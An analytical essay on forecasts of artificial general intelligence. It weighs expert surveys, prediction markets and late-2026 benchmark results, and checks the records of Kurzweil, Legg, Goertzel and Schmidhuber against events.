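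People who quote only the year 2050 leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, given that it happens at all, and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives

$$0.80 \times 0.25 = 20\%$$

for a date before 2040. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures. The experts' overall median is therefore closer to 2057 than to 2050. These are rough figures, because they combine the middle answers to two questions.

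A small poll in October 2026 gave much earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was around 2029 to 2031. But 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect one within five years.

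The Cybernews definition is easier to meet and has no limit on cost, and the two surveys reached different people. The gap of about two decades between their results therefore does not mean that expert opinion changed between May and October. The conference surveys also do not represent everyone who works on AI. Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

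On Metaculus, a website where anybody can post and revise forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system also moved earlier, from around 2050 at the beginning of 2022 to the early 2030s by the end of 2023. It has stayed roughly there. To count, a system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. Metaculus forecasters see how their shorter-term predictions turn out, so they get some of the feedback that most AI experts lack. But they are volunteers, and a question about AGI probably attracts people who expect it soon.

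A group's median forecast can also hide strong disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical questions. In 2025, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%, although both groups could read the same papers. Armstrong and Sotala argued that when large numbers of experts disagree, outsiders usually can't tell who is right.

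### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Forecasts of other technologies provide a larger sample, but few people have checked them carefully. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found little reliable evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because most old forecasts were too vague to score and did not include probabilities.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century, from two-way pocket phones to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had, which Albright attributed to the steady fall in the costs of these technologies.

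That result is encouraging for people who forecast computing power, as Moravec did, but less so for people who forecast AGI. Kahn and Wiener's successes were mostly things that engineers could build once the parts were cheap enough.

In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues compared several hundred technology forecasts with what happened. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

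Energy experts have mostly been too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Simple extrapolations were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, but nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress. Solar panels, for example, became cheap much sooner than most experts expected.

The failed AI forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s are therefore a good reason to distrust precise dates, but not to add 20 years to every new forecast. On some questions, AI researchers have recently expected progress to be slower than it was, as the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 showed.

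## Named forecasters checked against events

Group statistics do not show which forecasters to believe. Kurzweil, Legg, Goertzel and Schmidhuber have each repeated a forecast for well over a decade, so we can compare what they wrote at the time with what happened. Each could be right about the date of AGI, the route engineers take to it, or the steps on the way. Most of their dates are still to come, but some people in the industry now say AGI already exists. If they are right, some of these forecasts have come true early.

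### What AI could do in late 2026

Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 a computer would fool about 30% of judges in a five-minute conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled test of this kind. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

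GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without the role, its rate was 36%. The judges were students and paid online participants with no special skill at detecting machines. Five minutes is also too short to test much knowledge or reasoning.

A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well a program copes with something unfamiliar. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The score for each level depends on how many actions the program takes, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

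$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A program that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1%, not 10%. The baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would also score below 100%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. A program that solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would get about the same score. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages its memory. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets any model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory.

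OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise older material. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts part of this argument in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but allows general settings that every customer can use. On that view, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools, and 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with other companies' models.

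Neither figure shows that a model performs equally well in every new situation. Companies have known the format of the games since March and could train on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model.

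METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. In May 2026, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%, so it was far from reliable on two-day tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software and have clear goals and definite scores, which much paid work lacks.

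### Whether AGI has arrived

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, its co-founder Greg Brockman said yes to the question of whether AGI had arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) describes his answer as "yes-ish". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definition.

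Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes both men. Huang never defined AGI, and he sells AI hardware. Marcus had helped write a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but in this argument he instead used ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence. One requires a Nobel-quality discovery made with little or no human help, and very few people could make such a discovery even with help.

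Marcus calls Astra impressive and says it vindicates his long campaign for AI that builds explicit symbolic models of the world. Gleem quotes the passage in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum. So the two sides disagree more about how much a machine must do to count as AGI than about what Astra can do.

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Puzzle games cannot show whether a system meets that definition. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations (EconoTimes, 2026).

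Legg has proposed a test for "minimal AGI" that is stricter than the name suggests. According to The Decoder, a system would first have to pass tests of every cognitive task that people typically do. Teams of people with full access to the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and it would qualify only if they found none. Nobody has reported a system that passes.

Definitions matter just as much for the milestones in the AGI-09 survey. AI Impacts, for example, describes the third-grade milestone as passing an online test for third graders.

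| Milestone | AGI-09 median | On an easy reading | On a hard reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade problem solving | 2030 | A written test: reached by 2023, when GPT-4 was passing exams for adults | Coping with a child's whole day: not shown |
| Turing test | 2040 | Five minutes with ordinary judges: reached in 2025 | An hour or more with expert judges: not shown |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | A program at the centre of prize-winning work: AlphaFold, in 2024 | A program that does such work without people: not shown |

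AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The survey's respondents gave dates that were 7, 15 and 21 years too late on the easy readings, while their forecasts on the hard readings are not yet settled.

The milestones were also poorer signs of general intelligence than they seemed in 2009. A program could pass for human in a short chat well before people could trust it with most jobs. A forecaster who expected a program to pass the Turing test early might therefore have been right about that but wrong about what would follow.

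### Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so two sets have come due. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. One volunteer judged all 172, and the others judged at least ten each. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers had to consider whether each statement would have helped someone making plans in 1999, not whether it looked impressive afterwards.

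Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Volunteers' verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil rated his predictions for 2009 far more accurate than the volunteers did. He claimed 102 of 108 were correct (94%) in one assessment and 127 of 147 (86%) in another, while the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true.

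One reason is that the two sides divided the text differently, according to a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post about the results. Suppose a prediction has three parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true. Scored separately, the parts will be right 80% of the time. If the parts are independent, a judge who requires all three will pass the prediction 51% of the time, and one who requires any two will pass it 90% of the time.

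However, splitting predictions into separate statements cannot explain the whole gap. The volunteers' verdicts of false and weakly false correspond to about 79 of the 172 statements. If Kurzweil's 147 predictions covered the same passages, the 127 he counted as correct would contain at least 127 statements, leaving at most 45 for the other 20. At least 34 of the statements the volunteers rejected would then belong to predictions he counted as correct.

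So Kurzweil must also have read his predictions more generously, which their wording made easy. For example, he wrote that by 2019 computers would be embedded in furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. Smart watches and pacemakers make this true if a few examples are enough, but it is false if he meant most tables and shirts. Another comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* says that some of the mismatch may be due to misunderstanding, which would usually count against him because a randomly misread prediction is more likely to be false. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions difficult to score.

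Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's 42% was impressive for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific. A separate group of volunteers, who did not assess the predictions in random order, was harsher, rating 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues were more worried by Kurzweil's self-assessment, because a forecaster who marks nearly everything correct learns little from feedback. They advised readers to trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

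They also tested Kurzweil's model itself, the "law of accelerating returns", by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. The law covers the evolution of life as well as technology. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, so the law's timetable looks accidental, and they judged the law almost certainly wrong as a general theory. The part about computing holds up better under this test, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation like the present one in which computers had not improved exponentially.

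His predictions for 2019 failed most often on virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people think the caller was in the room, and he expected a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. He was right that computers would become much faster, but wrong about what people would build with them and want to use.

Some of these predictions may only be early, and the length of the delay affects what they imply for Kurzweil's forecast of a human-level machine in 2029. If his dates are all ten years too soon, the machine arrives in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the 30 years from 1999 to 2029 become 60, and it arrives in 2059. Two sets of results are too few to choose between these patterns, and there may be no consistent pattern.

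Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is unresolved. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but Kurzweil agreed to harder rules in his bet with Kapor. Three judges each question the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must fool at least two judges and seem at least as human as two of the three people.

### Legg

Legg made his forecast easier to check by publishing probabilities. At the end of 2009 he gave 90% odds that roughly human-level AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036, according to *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Carl Shulman, a writer on AI forecasting, objected in the comments that other well-informed people disagreed, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he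 admitted his sample was probably biased.

Shane Legg's most recent statement gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates it to December 2025 and says he first gave those odds for minimal AGI in 2009. That is not quite right, because in 2009 he gave 2028 as his mean for "roughly human level AGI". In a 2011 interview, he gave 2028 as his 50% year, with a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050.

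The log-normal curve Legg described at the end of 2011 reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years before the date he gave in the interview. He has been steady about the middle of his forecast but much less definite about how late AGI might arrive.

The same curve gave AGI a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. Anyone still using the curve who believed that AGI had not arrived by then would have had to rule out those years, which moves the median from about 2027 to about 2030. Legg still said 2028. Either progress since 2011 had encouraged him, or minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind then.

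His predictions of intermediate steps toward AGI were close but early. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, and Frontier did so in 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. The nearest match is probably Gato, which DeepMind announced in 2022. Gato used one network to caption pictures, hold conversations, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound, and it came more than two years later than he predicted.

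In the 2011 interview he also said that AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding from one to another. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this, because each game is new to the player. Its games are simple grids, though, and a good score does not show that learning one game helped a model with the next.

Legg predicted the route to artificial general intelligence better than most forecasters. He saw the brain as a reinforcement learning system attached to a cortex that builds layered models of the world. He doubted that neuroscientists would explain the cortex soon, and expected machine learning to supply a substitute first. Today's leading systems do learn a general model from data and then improve through reinforcement learning, but they don't use the methods he named, such as deep belief networks.

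He also thought in 2009 that computing power was no longer the obstacle and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. The fastest computer of that year would have needed about 360 years to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that trained GPT-4. A computer with the speed he expected by 2020 would need under eight months. His claim was reasonable only because he was also right that hardware would keep improving.

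### Goertzel and "if we really try"

Goertzel's first well-known forecast, in his 2006 talk, was a positive singularity in 2016 if people really tried. He has given many other dates since.

| When | What he said | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Ten years, if we really try | 2016 |
| 2009 | Seven years left, on the same condition | 2016 |
| 2018 | Less than ten years to human-level AI | Before late 2028 |
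| 2023 | AGI is five years away | 2028 |
| 2026 | Best guess for the breakthrough | 2027–28 |

Goertzel's 2009 figure comes from The New Atlantis (2009), which covered his talk at that year's Singularity Summit. He gave the 2018 forecast at a conference in Prague. *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (Robitzski, 2018) reports that he also jokingly gave a more exact date there, 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday. He calls a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*.

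Between 2006 and 2018 his predicted date slipped by about twelve years, so it stayed about as far away as before, a common complaint about AI forecasts. Since 2018 it has stayed near 2028, varying slightly in interviews from the mid-2020s. In Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said 2029 or 2030 was most likely. Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years* gives his range for a machine as intelligent as "a really smart human on their best day". That is a higher standard than Legg's, so the two men's similar dates are for different events.

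Goertzel does not accept that his 2006 forecast failed. According to Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel argues that the singularity has not happened because humanity has not really tried. He seems to have an enormous effort in mind, since he compares it with the $4 trillion he says the US government put into the economy after the 2008 financial crisis.

Logically he has a point. A forecast of this kind is like a bet that the parties call off if its condition is not met. In symbols, with *A* for AGI by 2016 and *E* for a serious effort,

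$$P(A) = P(A \mid E)\,P(E) + P(A \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Goertzel made a claim only about *P(A | E)*, the probability of AGI by 2016 given a serious effort to build it. He could have put that probability at 60% and still thought AGI by 2016 was unlikely. If a serious effort had a 5% chance of happening, and AGI was practically impossible without one, the overall chance was 3%.

This defence also means that the forecast earns no credit. People in 2006 could not use it to estimate when AGI would arrive unless they also knew how much effort to expect. Goertzel did not say how much money or how many people would count as really trying, so he can always say that the condition was not met. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI. If that effort began in 2023, the forecast's ten years would end in 2033. But most of the money has gone to large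 language models, which he thinks are unlikely to be enough, so he could reasonably refuse to count it.

A conditional forecast can be scored if its author names the amount of funding, the deadline and a judge beforehand. Even without those, it implies a rate of progress that outsiders can check. If a full effort would finish the job in ten years, a project with a tenth of the resources should do about a tenth of the work in that time. After 20 years it should have done about a fifth of the work and have results that are hard to get by other means. OpenCog and Hyperon have produced few published results of that kind. This is evidence against the original estimate, but not strong evidence, because a complex design might do little until most of its parts are in place.

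His 2018 forecast had no such condition, and its deadline is 2028. He also said then that AGI needed no fundamentally new algorithms, only better ways of connecting existing ones. Nobody can test this claim until someone builds an AGI.

He predicted that in 2026 AI would contribute to mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and that looks right. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a language model, not the kind of system he is building.

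### Schmidhuber's Omega

Schmidhuber predicts that the great events of history will start to come infinitely close together around 2040, at a moment he calls the "Omega point". Armstrong and colleagues cite this as a forecast that needs careful reading to determine what would count as success. AGI would presumably have to arrive by then, but it could arrive much earlier without contradicting him.

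He reached the date in *The New AI* (2003) by looking at the history of computing, and called it a naive and speculative guess. Schmidhuber (2007) describes the pattern. About half a century separates the first general-purpose computers, around 1940, from the World Wide Web in 1990. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the next upheaval comes after 25 years, in 2015, and the whole series ends at

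$$1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + \dots = 2040$$

The remaining gaps always add up to the last complete one, so the end date depends only on the two most recent events in the list. If the upheaval due in 2015 was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the last gap is 22 years and the series ends in 2034. Choosing the transformer (2017) instead gives 2044, and choosing ChatGPT (2022) gives 2054.

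Schmidhuber has hardly changed his predicted date for Omega. In 2007 he widened it to 2030–2040. Schmidhuber (2012) says "the next few decades", and in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) he returns to "2040 or so". He has changed his argument more. The version he found in 2014 starts with the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and each later event is about a quarter as far from Omega as the one before it.

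The longer history adds almost nothing to the case for 2040. Moving Omega to 2100 would change the time since the Big Bang, or since the first life on Earth, by far less than anybody can measure. Only the last few events are recent enough for the difference between 2040 and 2100 to matter, and he had the most freedom in choosing those.

In 2003 Schmidhuber was confident that any upheaval in 2015 would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like those of the Gödel machine. AI did go through an upheaval at about that time, but it came from deep neural networks. His own laboratory was already helping to develop these when he made the prediction, and Google used one of its networks for speech recognition in 2015. He also expected some computers to match the brain's raw power by 2015, and they did by Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His pattern puts the next upheaval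 in 2027 or 2028.

### Date, route and steps compared

| Forecaster | Date | Route | Steps on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2029: cannot yet be judged | Right about cheaper computing; mostly wrong about learning from brain scans | 42% true or weakly true for 2009, 24% for 2019 |
| Legg | Even odds by 2028: cannot yet be judged | Mostly right in outline, wrong about particular methods | Close, but two or more years early |
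| Goertzel | 2016, if people really tried: cannot be scored. Before late 2028: cannot yet be judged | Cannot yet be judged; the leading systems use a different design | Right about mathematics in 2026; his own project has shown little |
| Schmidhuber | About 2040: cannot yet be judged | Gödel-machine search has not led to today's systems | Right about an upheaval near 2015, wrong about its cause |

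The entries for dates assume that AGI has not arrived. Huang thinks it has, which would mean Kurzweil's and Legg's dates were two or three years too late. Markram promised a simulated human brain by 2019 and missed that date. He is the only well-known forecaster here who set a firm, unconditional date for his main goal that has already passed.

Kurzweil, Legg and Goertzel all now expect AGI between 2027 and 2029. Kurzweil expected it to come from studying the brain, Legg from machine learning with some hints from neuroscience, and Goertzel from combining several methods in one system. If AGI arrives in those years, all three will have been right about the date, but the date alone won't show whose account of intelligence is better.
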